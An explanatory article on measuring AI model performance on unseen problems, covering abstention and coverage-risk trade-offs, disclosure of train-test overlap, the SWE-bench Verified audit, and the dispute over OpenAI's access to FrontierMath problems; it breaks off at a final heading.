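# Reporting AI performance on unseen problems, and AI models that decline problems beyond their competence

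## Unseen problems, coverage and the price of a wrong answer

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with known answers, and publish the share that a model gets right. Readers use this score to predict how the model will do on other problems. A law firm that buys a model because it scored 85% will use it on the firm's own problems, so the score matters only as far as the performance carries over to them. Computer scientists call this carry-over generalisation.

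A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, because any answer would probably be wrong or because the question has none. Deciding whether to abstain is also a forecast, but about one problem instead of a whole class of them, and the model can err by withholding a right answer or giving a wrong one.

The option to decline is much older than chatbots. Chow (1957) treated the design of machines that read printed characters on cheques and similar documents as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer either assigns a penalty to each consequence of the machine's decisions and minimises the expected total, or sets how often the machine may reject a character and minimises the remaining errors.

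### What makes a score count for unseen problems

Developers train a model on data, then tune it by comparing versions and adjusting settings. Problems used in either stage make a poor test, because the model can reproduce a remembered answer that it could not have worked out. A held-out set is a set of test problems that developers keep out of both stages. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, published in the Bell System Technical Journal in March 1962, described testing on separate data as already "the popular procedure". Engineers tested a recognition machine on patterns they had not used to design it, and used the proportions it misread or rejected to estimate its error and rejection probabilities.

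Keeping test problems out of the training data is harder with language models, because they learn from text gathered across the public web. Anything published may end up in the training data, including a reworded copy of a test problem or a forum post that solves it. Train-test overlap, also called contamination, is the extent to which test problems or close copies of them were in the training data. It can raise a score, and outsiders cannot tell from the score by how much. Some benchmark keepers therefore do not publish their test problems. Only the keeper sees a private set, so in practice the model has to run on machines that the keeper controls. A semi-private set is also unpublished, but the keeper sends it to outside models when testing them. The problems then pass through the servers of the company whose model is being tested, and the protection depends partly on what that company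 does with them.

Repeated use can make a hidden test set less reliable, even if nobody reads the problems. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model, each of which would get 60% of such problems right in the long run, and scores all twenty on the same 100 hidden problems. If luck affects each version's score independently, the best score will be near 69%. A developer who publishes that score has tuned to the set without seeing its problems.

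Even an honestly measured score depends partly on luck. A model that gets 60 of 100 problems right might have got 55 or 66 on another 100 of the same kind. Researchers usually show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that captures the true rate 95 times in 100. The interval runs from about 50% to 69% for 60 out of 100, and from 57% to 63% for 600 out of 1,000. A five-point lead on a set of 100 is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. The interval accounts only for chance in which problems were drawn. It assumes that they are a random sample of the kind the reader cares about, and it doesn't correct for overlap with the training data.

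### Why a model might decline

A problem is too hard for a model when the model's chance of answering correctly falls below what the use requires. Experimenters have to set this threshold by convention. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) let each model try a problem five times. They counted an open-ended mathematics problem as within the model's ability if at least one attempt succeeded, but a multiple-choice science question only if at least three did, since a guess among listed options succeeds more often. A stricter convention puts more problems beyond the same model, so whether a problem is too hard depends on the test procedure as well as the model. Yang and colleagues also report that current models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt problems they cannot solve.

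One source of such failures is patchy training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, analyse arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern a model could learn. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. Other failures come from the model's design. Language models are poorly suited to counting letters because they process text in chunks called tokens, which are usually longer than one letter.

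A problem may instead be unlike anything the model was trained or tested on. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls declining such problems novelty rejection. It attributes the novelty to training sets that cannot cover every situation, broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the model, and changes in the world since training. The model may still get an unfamiliar problem right, but nobody has grounds for saying how likely that is, because the benchmark score and any confidence figure checked against it both come from familiar problems.

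And some questions have no answer. Information is missing, or a premise is false, and no one could answer the question as posed. Kalai and colleagues expect such questions to persist however good models become, and give unlisted birthdays as an example. (The person concerned knows the date, of course. "Unanswerable" here means unanswerable from any record that a model or its user could consult.)

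The older literature draws these distinctions differently. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection, which covers every region where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer. They say this can arise because the input doesn't determine the answer, perhaps because a relevant feature is missing, or because this type of model cannot represent the true relation, as when a straight line has to separate classes with a curved boundary. More training data fixes neither problem, but a more capable model fixes the second. This difference helps in deciding what to do after a model abstains. An out-of-range problem can go to a stronger model or a person, while an unanswerable question has to go back to whoever asked it, with the gap or false premise pointed out.

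These cases also need different detection methods. A filter that examines only the incoming problem can compare it with the training data and reject it if it is unfamiliar. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter is typically used only to detect novelty, because it has no access to the model's output. Detecting a familiar-looking problem that the model will get wrong requires some measure of confidence in its answer.

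Refusing a harmful request is different from declining a problem beyond the model's competence. A model that refuses to give instructions for making a nerve agent may be able to give them correctly, but its developer trained it to refuse because of what the asker might do with a correct answer. An evaluator who counts such refusals as abstentions may overstate the model's ability to detect its own limits, and one who counts them as errors may understate what the model can do.

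### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe a model that may abstain. Coverage is the share of all problems that it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines both formally. It represents the system as a pair of functions, where f produces an answer to each problem x and g(x) is the probability that the system releases that answer. Coverage is the average of g over all the problems that might arrive. Risk is the average of loss times g over the same problems, divided by coverage, which equals the average loss on the released answers. Nobody can observe that full set of problems, so a test can only estimate coverage and risk.

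Most systems can be made more or less cautious by changing how confident they must be before answering. Raising this threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence figures are reasonably reliable, lowers risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. At full coverage, it shows the ordinary error rate. A buyer who can tolerate 2% errors can use the curve to find what share of questions the system would still answer at that rate.

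Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, had described recognition systems by the same trade-off, between error and reject rates, and derived the best possible rejection rule for a designer who knows the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what a system can guarantee with only a finite training sample, especially when it must never err. They assumed problems without noise, so that a perfect rule exists. If there are finitely many candidate rules, a system that answers only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree will never err, and the share of problems it rejects shrinks towards zero as the training sample grows. With infinitely many candidates, a system may have to reject every problem to be certain of never erring. They found a population of problems where this happens even with simple straight-line classifiers.

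Reports often combine coverage and accuracy into one number, and the choice of number can decide which system looks better. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to leave out, since the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. A fair comparison would measure both models' risk, the share of their answers that are wrong, at equal coverage.

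### When to answer

How much coverage to give up depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining earns nothing, so answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L / (1 + L).

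When the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 1, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues also describe this rule as partial credit. Giving three quarters of a mark for a blank and nothing for an error is equivalent to setting L = 3. They argue that L should depend on the situation, since an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift, so they propose "open rubric" questions, which tell the model the penalty.

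At L = 0 the threshold is zero. Most benchmarks mark this way, giving a point for a right answer and nothing for an error or a blank. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such marking, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

Chow's rule is the same rule in different units. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state it as rejecting a case, or abstaining, whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold set by the relative penalties for error and rejection. The penalties can be converted by measuring each outcome against a right answer. Abstaining then loses 1 and an error loses 1 + L, so the penalty for abstaining is 1/(1 + L) of the penalty for an error, and the model should answer only when its chance of error is below that fraction.

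Hellman and Raviv also give an upper limit on the share of cases the rule rejects. Each rejected case has a chance of error above 1 minus the threshold, and answering the rejected cases could not produce more errors than answering every case. The share rejected is therefore at most the system's error rate when it answers everything, divided by 1 minus the threshold. For example, a system with a 5% error rate rejects at most half of its cases at a 90% threshold.

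All this assumes that p is known, but in practice a confidence estimator, a method of scoring how likely an answer is to be right, has to supply it. If a model reports 80% confidence on problems that it gets right 70% of the time, it will answer at L = 3 and lose a fifth of a point per problem on average. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, prevents this, but a user may not need full calibration. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared three goals: minimising total loss, answering as much as possible under a cap on risk, and minimising risk at a required coverage. They proved that all three lead to the same strategy of answering the cases with the lowest expected loss and rejecting the rest, with at most a random choice at the boundary. This strategy only needs a score that ranks cases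 correctly. With such a score, a model that is right 70% of the time when it reports 80% can still achieve the best possible trade-off between risk and coverage, provided that someone sets the cut-off from test results rather than from the stated confidence.

### One hundred problems

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. Its coverage is 100% and its risk is 40%. Its developer then lets it abstain, and it skips 30 problems, of which it would have answered 24 wrongly and 6 correctly. It now answers 70 problems, 54 correctly and 16 wrongly. Coverage falls to 70% and risk to 16/70, or about 23%. Accuracy over all 100 problems also falls, from 60% to 54%, so the model would rank lower for abstaining on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

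Whether it is worse depends on L. Answering everything scores 60 − 40L points, and abstaining on the 30 problems scores 54 − 16L. Abstaining loses 6 points but avoids 24L in penalties, so it scores higher when L is above 1/4. The threshold rule gives the same figure, because the model had a 20% chance (6 in 30) of being right on the problems it left out, and L/(1 + L) equals 20% when L is 1/4.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Chance of being right needed to answer | Points, answering all 100 | Points, abstaining on 30 | Points, abstaining on all |
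|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −90 | 0 |

At L = 9, a model that never answered would score higher than both versions. The 70 remaining answers are right 77% of the time, which is not enough to offset the penalty for wrong answers. The model would have to be even more selective to be useful.

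The gain comes from which problems the model left out. Had it dropped 30 at random, it would have lost about 18 right answers along with 12 wrong ones. Its risk would have stayed at 40%, even though the number of wrong answers would have fallen from 40 to 28. Zhang and colleagues warn that random withholding lowers the count of errors without improving any decision. In the example, 80% of the abstentions were on problems the model would have got wrong, twice the rate expected by chance.

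Thirty abstentions are a small sample, though. The 95% interval for 6 right out of 30 runs from about 10% to 37%, so the break-even value of L could be between roughly 0.1 and 0.6. A firm that loses half as much on a wrong answer as it earns on a right one could not be sure from this test that the abstentions were worthwhile.

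## What developers disclose about overlap between training data and tests

Unless a developer publishes its language model's training data, only the developer can search that data for test problems. Readers of a public test score therefore depend on what the developer tells them about overlap. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) surveyed what 30 developers had disclosed about overlap for their flagship language models. They considered only results published before 1 September 2024.

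### Nine models out of thirty

For each model, the Stanford team collected the papers, technical reports and web pages in which the developer gave scores on public tests. They searched these documents for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap", then gave the developer a 1 or a 0. A developer got a 1 if it published its training data, because outsiders could then measure the overlap themselves. If it kept the data private, it could still get a 1 by publishing meaningful overlap figures for public tests on which it reported scores and clearly explaining how it had calculated them. Removing test problems from the training data also counted, as an implied overlap of zero.

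The team then wrote to every developer that had scored 0 and invited it to contest the score or publish more. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, ran the team's script on its training data and released the results. Alibaba added an overlap analysis to the technical report on its Qwen2 model, and Apple specified which tests it had filtered out of its training data.

Nine developers ended with a 1, including these three, so only six had met the standard before anyone asked. Four of the nine had published their training data: EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and BigCode. The other five were OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple. Of the 21 that scored 0, Google had given too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the rest had published no analysis at all. (The paper's text says 23 models remained, but its table lists 21.)

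A score of 1 required little. Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of anyone's method, and they accepted partial reports. OpenAI had reported overlap for six of the eight public test sets on which it published GPT-4 results, and Alibaba for eight of fourteen. A reported overlap also does not show that a developer has a worse problem than competitors that did not report. Writer found some overlap on 13 of the 27 test sets it checked, and nobody outside the other companies knows what the same search would find in their data. The survey covers models from 2024, all since superseded, so it does not show how many developers report overlap now.

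The authors ask developers that report a score on a public test to release their training data, publish overlap statistics for that test, or do both. Developers may choose the tests and the method. The authors compare this to the norm in statistics of publishing confidence intervals with results.

### How string matching works

Most developers measure overlap by looking for identical stretches of text. They split the test question and the training documents into tokens, then list every n-gram, or run of n consecutive tokens, in the question. The most common choice of n is 13, which gives 28 overlapping n-grams for a 40-token question. The developers search the training data for each n-gram and use the matches to calculate a score for the question.

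Suppose a training document contains 20 consecutive tokens of that question. Eight of the 28 runs then match. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways of scoring this:

- Binary overlap, the most common, counts the whole question as overlapping, because a single match is enough.
- Jaccard overlap is the share of the question's runs that match, here 8 out of 28, or 29%.
- Token overlap is the share of the question's tokens that lie inside a match, here 20 out of 40, or 50%.

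A developer that searched for runs of 25 tokens would have found no overlap. The last step is to combine the scores of all the questions and, ideally, recalculate the model's accuracy without the flagged ones. If accuracy falls sharply, overlap may have raised the original score, or the flagged questions may have been easier, since people copy simple, well-known problems most.

Developers differ in almost every detail of this procedure. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data. For a 600-character question, this checks at most a quarter of the text. Meta looked for matching runs of eight tokens and flagged a question when the share of its tokens in those runs passed a threshold set separately for each test. Apple deleted training documents that shared runs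 of 4 to 13 tokens with a test, but ignored runs so common that they appeared to be ordinary phrases. An overlap of 5% at one company and 10% at another therefore does not show which model's training data contained more of the test.

Matching can also flag harmless text. "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the" is a stock phrase from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It is 14 words long, so a 13-word search would flag any question containing it if another LSAT paper in the training data used the same phrase, even if the question itself was not in the data.

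Paraphrases cause the opposite error. If someone copies a 25-token question and changes the middle token, the copy shares two runs of 12 tokens with the original but none of 13. The search finds nothing, although a model trained on the copy has in effect seen the question. A translation may share no long run with the original. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that substantial overlap can remain after filtering with OpenAI's method. Some researchers instead compare meanings, using numerical representations of the text or asking another language model whether two passages match.

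A search can also miss a test question if it covers only part of the training data. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training, and then adjust it on smaller collections, such as worked examples and human ratings. OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4 compared the tests only with the pre-training data, so it would have missed a question that appeared only in the later data. Alibaba searched the data from both stages. According to Zhang and colleagues, public reports often omit which data went into which stage, and the companies' internal records may be just as incomplete.

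### A new test of the same kind

Outsiders can look for signs of overlap by questioning the model. They can give it the name of a test and the beginning of a question, and check whether it continues word for word. They can also check whether it has memorised the order of the questions, as it may have if it was trained on the published test. Test designers can include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to find the test in their training data and remove it. A model that reproduces the string was probably trained on the test. But copies of a test often lack the string, and a developer could train its model not to reveal what it has memorised.

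Comparing a model's results on old and new problems can suggest overlap even when the developer doesn't disclose any. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and said there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that GPT-4 was later found to solve ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones tried. The difference is striking, but the sample was tiny and the newer problems might have been harder.

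GSM1k was an attempt to control for difficulty. It is a set of about 1,200 problems designed to match GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI published in 2021. Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, described GSM1k in the 2024 paper *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the problems without help from language models. The researchers checked that the two sets were similar in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve. They kept GSM1k unpublished.

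Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation explained part of the difference. Small drops mean little, because a model that gets about 80% right can differ by roughly 3 points between two sets of this size by chance alone.

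A model that scores as well on a twin test as on GSM8K may still have seen GSM8K but learned the arithmetic well enough that seeing the problems made no difference. A twin test measures whether the score carries over to unseen problems, while string matching measures only exposure, so the effect on the score still has to be estimated. However, someone has to write the twin test, show that it is equally hard, and replace it once it has leaked.

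### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

An audit can reveal faults that string matching and a twin test would both miss. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes from a fault or request that users reported and programmers later resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. The model passes only if its code passes every test, including tests it cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removing those with defects.

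OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI's staff asked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked any fault they reported.

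The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 49 cases, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix with a different name failed. In 26 cases, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

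The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

Some models knew details that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff had judged almost impossible. One of them required an unspecified parameter called `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning the model mentioned that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. The faulty tests and the overlap therefore made each other worse, because when a test requires an unstated detail, a model that remembers the original fix passes, while an equally capable model that doesn't will probably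 fail.

To check more widely whether models had seen the test problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the problem, the original fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A second model judged how much specific information the responses contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in the strongest cases. All three of the models GPT-5 questioned reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number.

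This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It is much weaker evidence of how much their scores depended on it, because OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. Those examples don't fully support OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure. The evidence of faulty tests is stronger and would be reason enough to distrust small differences between the highest scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the test "Flawed" on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

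OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder cases of exposure. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A disclosure about overlap would not have revealed this problem.

### Official guidance and rules

No rule identified here requires an American developer to publish overlap figures. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article about the draft, the guide recommends using canary strings to check whether a model saw the test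 questions in training. It also advises evaluators to record settings such as reasoning effort, which alone can change a score.

A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, also gives technical advice, in this case on uncertainty. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent, and the trade publication ExecutiveGov notes that the two require different calculations. A developer making a claim about unseen problems needs the second figure. NIST recommends estimating it with generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in difficulty between questions, and tried the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

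MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026 that NIST has also begun testing models itself on data it withholds from developers. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, and participation is optional. International guidance from the same month does little to fill the gap on reporting, because the advice on automated tests from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results.

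Companies can follow the European Union's optional code of practice to comply with its binding law on general-purpose AI, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance by other means instead. The law's rules on these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later.

The code's most relevant passages apply only to the most advanced models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk. The drafters assumed that these passages would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to rigorous evaluations of such risks, which includes "internal validity", or freedom from methodological faults that could undermine the results. The glossary lists ways to demonstrate this, including large enough samples, measures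 of statistical significance, and keeping test data out of training by separating the two and respecting canary strings. These are examples, so a signatory could demonstrate validity in some other way.

Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission, which helps to protect semi-private test sets. They must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. These commitments do not require a company to publish an overlap figure beside an ordinary benchmark score in a product announcement.

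### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers treat the contents of their training data as a trade secret, which is a serious objection to publishing the data but a weaker one to publishing statistics about it. Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer run a public script on its own machines and hand over only a score for each test question. An outside group would then combine the scores and publish the result. Almost all the companies they dealt with were willing to share such scores if the scores didn't identify the questions or matching text.

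The proposal reduces the risk of revealing what is in the training data, but even a summary can reveal something. High overlap with a test built from novels or news articles would suggest that those texts were in the training data, and a company facing copyright claims may not want to publish that.

The computation required is a lesser obstacle. Training collections often run to several terabytes, and searching them takes the most computation. But a developer needs to search only once for each combination of training data and test, and outsiders can then combine the results in different ways with little computation. Zhang and colleagues describe n-gram matching as requiring little computation, and companies that filter test questions out of their training data already do much of this work. More elaborate searches for paraphrases would require more computation.

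The best objection to publishing overlap figures is that there is no agreed measure, so readers may make comparisons that the methods cannot support. The Stanford team answers that developers should publish anyway and describe their methods, because wider reporting would help to produce a standard. This is partly persuasive, because a figure with a clear method helps readers judge one company's score, even if they cannot use it to rank companies.

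Developers lack a reason to be the first to report overlap. A company that reports high overlap casts doubt on its own score, while a competitor that reports nothing avoids that doubt. Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to adopt a common procedure. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the researchers blame a lack of incentives for the procedure's failure to spread further. Benchmark maintainers could change this by separately listing scores that lack overlap figures.

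### What an adequate disclosure would contain

- An overlap figure for every public test on which the developer reports a score, or the training data itself, as Zhang and colleagues ask.
- The matching method in enough detail to repeat it, including the length of the matching runs and the threshold for flagging a question. This is also among the criteria of Zhang and colleagues.
- The stages of training that the search covered, a gap that Zhang and colleagues identify in existing reports.
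- The model's score with and without the flagged questions, following the practice of OpenAI and Alibaba that Zhang and colleagues describe.
- Whether the developer removed material marked with canary strings, a precaution listed in the EU code that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.
- The number of questions and the uncertainty of the score, with a statement of whether it concerns this test alone or similar unseen questions, the distinction drawn by NIST.
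- Known faults in the questions or the marking, and how many questions they affect. The audit by OpenAI shows why this belongs on the list.

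## FrontierMath: who may see the hidden problems

Keeping a benchmark unpublished avoids much of the trouble with overlap. But whoever pays for the problems may want to see them. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps and uses to test models. OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, paid for it.

### Writing and grading the problems

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a Tier 4 contributor recalls being asked to invent a problem that a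 professional mathematician would work on or give to an advanced postdoc.

A computer must be able to check each answer, which might be a very large whole number or an algebraic expression. Nobody has to read a proof, so Epoch can include hundreds of problems. First Proof, which asks for complete proofs of newly written research problems, has only ten in each batch. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted less than a 1% chance of guessing any answer without doing the mathematics. A model therefore gains almost nothing by guessing, even though there is no penalty for it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a wrong answer scores zero, the same as a missing one.

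A model can find the right number without the reasoning the problem's author had in mind. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone judged GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to his two problems valid but said they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Even when a problem is unpublished, work that helps solve it may already be in the literature. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

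### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. The agreement gave OpenAI the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems.

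When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, it gave the exact division for the unpublished problems:

| | Unpublished problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 are less protected than those in Tier 4. OpenAI had the questions for all 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 and lacked only the solutions. In Tier 4, it received neither the questions nor the solutions for 20 problems. OpenAI could have paid mathematicians to solve the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, or had its models try them many times and compared the answers, but no evidence has emerged that it did.

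Even those 20 questions reach OpenAI's servers when Epoch tests an OpenAI model, so this part of the benchmark is semi-private. For example, Epoch entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website to test GPT-5.2 Pro. It was more careful with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it through the hosting company Fireworks "for data security", according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

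### The dispute over disclosure

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then announced the partnership but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions until January 2025, after critics raised the matter.

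Many of the mathematicians had not known either. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most thought only Epoch would use their work, according to a post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The sponsor's identity could have affected whether they took part, since someone who is glad to help measure AI may not want to help one company improve its models.

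Epoch's explanations of this silence are hard to reconcile. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch as writing that the organisation was "restricted from disclosing the partnership" until around the launch of o3. But Epoch AI also says that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if only OpenAI's name was confidential, but then the contract does not explain why many contributors did not know about an industry sponsor. Epoch accepted that it should have told them and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start.

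Critics also worried that OpenAI could train on the problems. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. He added that AI companies benefit from test sets that their models have not seen. One critic there told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI's side denied training on the problems, or using them at all to guide the development of o1 or o3.

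Besiroglu's argument about incentives has some force, since a company that trains on its own test can no longer use it to measure progress. But a record score also helps sell a model, and outsiders cannot verify a verbal promise. FrontierMath would also be unusually convenient to train on, because a computer can grade its answers. *First Proof* (2026) points out that such answers are suitable for reinforcement learning, in which software automatically rewards a model for getting them right.

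As Besiroglu described it, the promise also covered only training, so OpenAI was still free to use the problems to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's denial covered more than the agreement did, but only for o1 and o3.

Withholding some solutions was meant to provide a check that did not depend on trust. But Epoch was still finalising those 50 problems in January 2025, so it could not use them to check o3's 25% when OpenAI announced it. The two organisations then published very different scores for a smaller model, o3-mini, and a commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness (the software around the model during a test), allowed more computation, or tested on different problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch used 290. None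 of these explanations requires cheating, but a reader who could not see the problems or OpenAI's harness could not tell which applied.

### Do OpenAI's models do better where it has the solutions?

If access to the solutions helped OpenAI's models, they should score higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI can access than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI has published scores on both sets for several models, including two runs of GPT-5 Pro described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4 are calculated from Epoch's percentages.

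| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where Epoch withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, at least once in two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had not received. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting, which would mean that the model had become better at the problems OpenAI held than at similar ones. The results are evidence against a large benefit from access, but the gap in the other direction is suspiciously wide. If the two groups were equally hard, a difference at least as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, according to a standard exact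 test. The three results are also not independent, because the models are related and faced the same 48 problems.

The held-out problems may have been easier, in which case the comparison could hide a modest benefit from access. Epoch could test this by publishing the same split for models from Anthropic or Google, which had no access. If those models also did much better on the held-out problems, the difference would come from the problems themselves.

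On Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI says this difference is not statistically significant, and neither is the same model's gap on Tier 4. But with only 53 held-out problems, the 95% interval for the gap in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the data are compatible with no benefit from access and also with a large one. A held-out set of this size can be used to detect wholesale memorisation, but probably not a five-point advantage.

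### Tier 4 from about 5% to 97.6%

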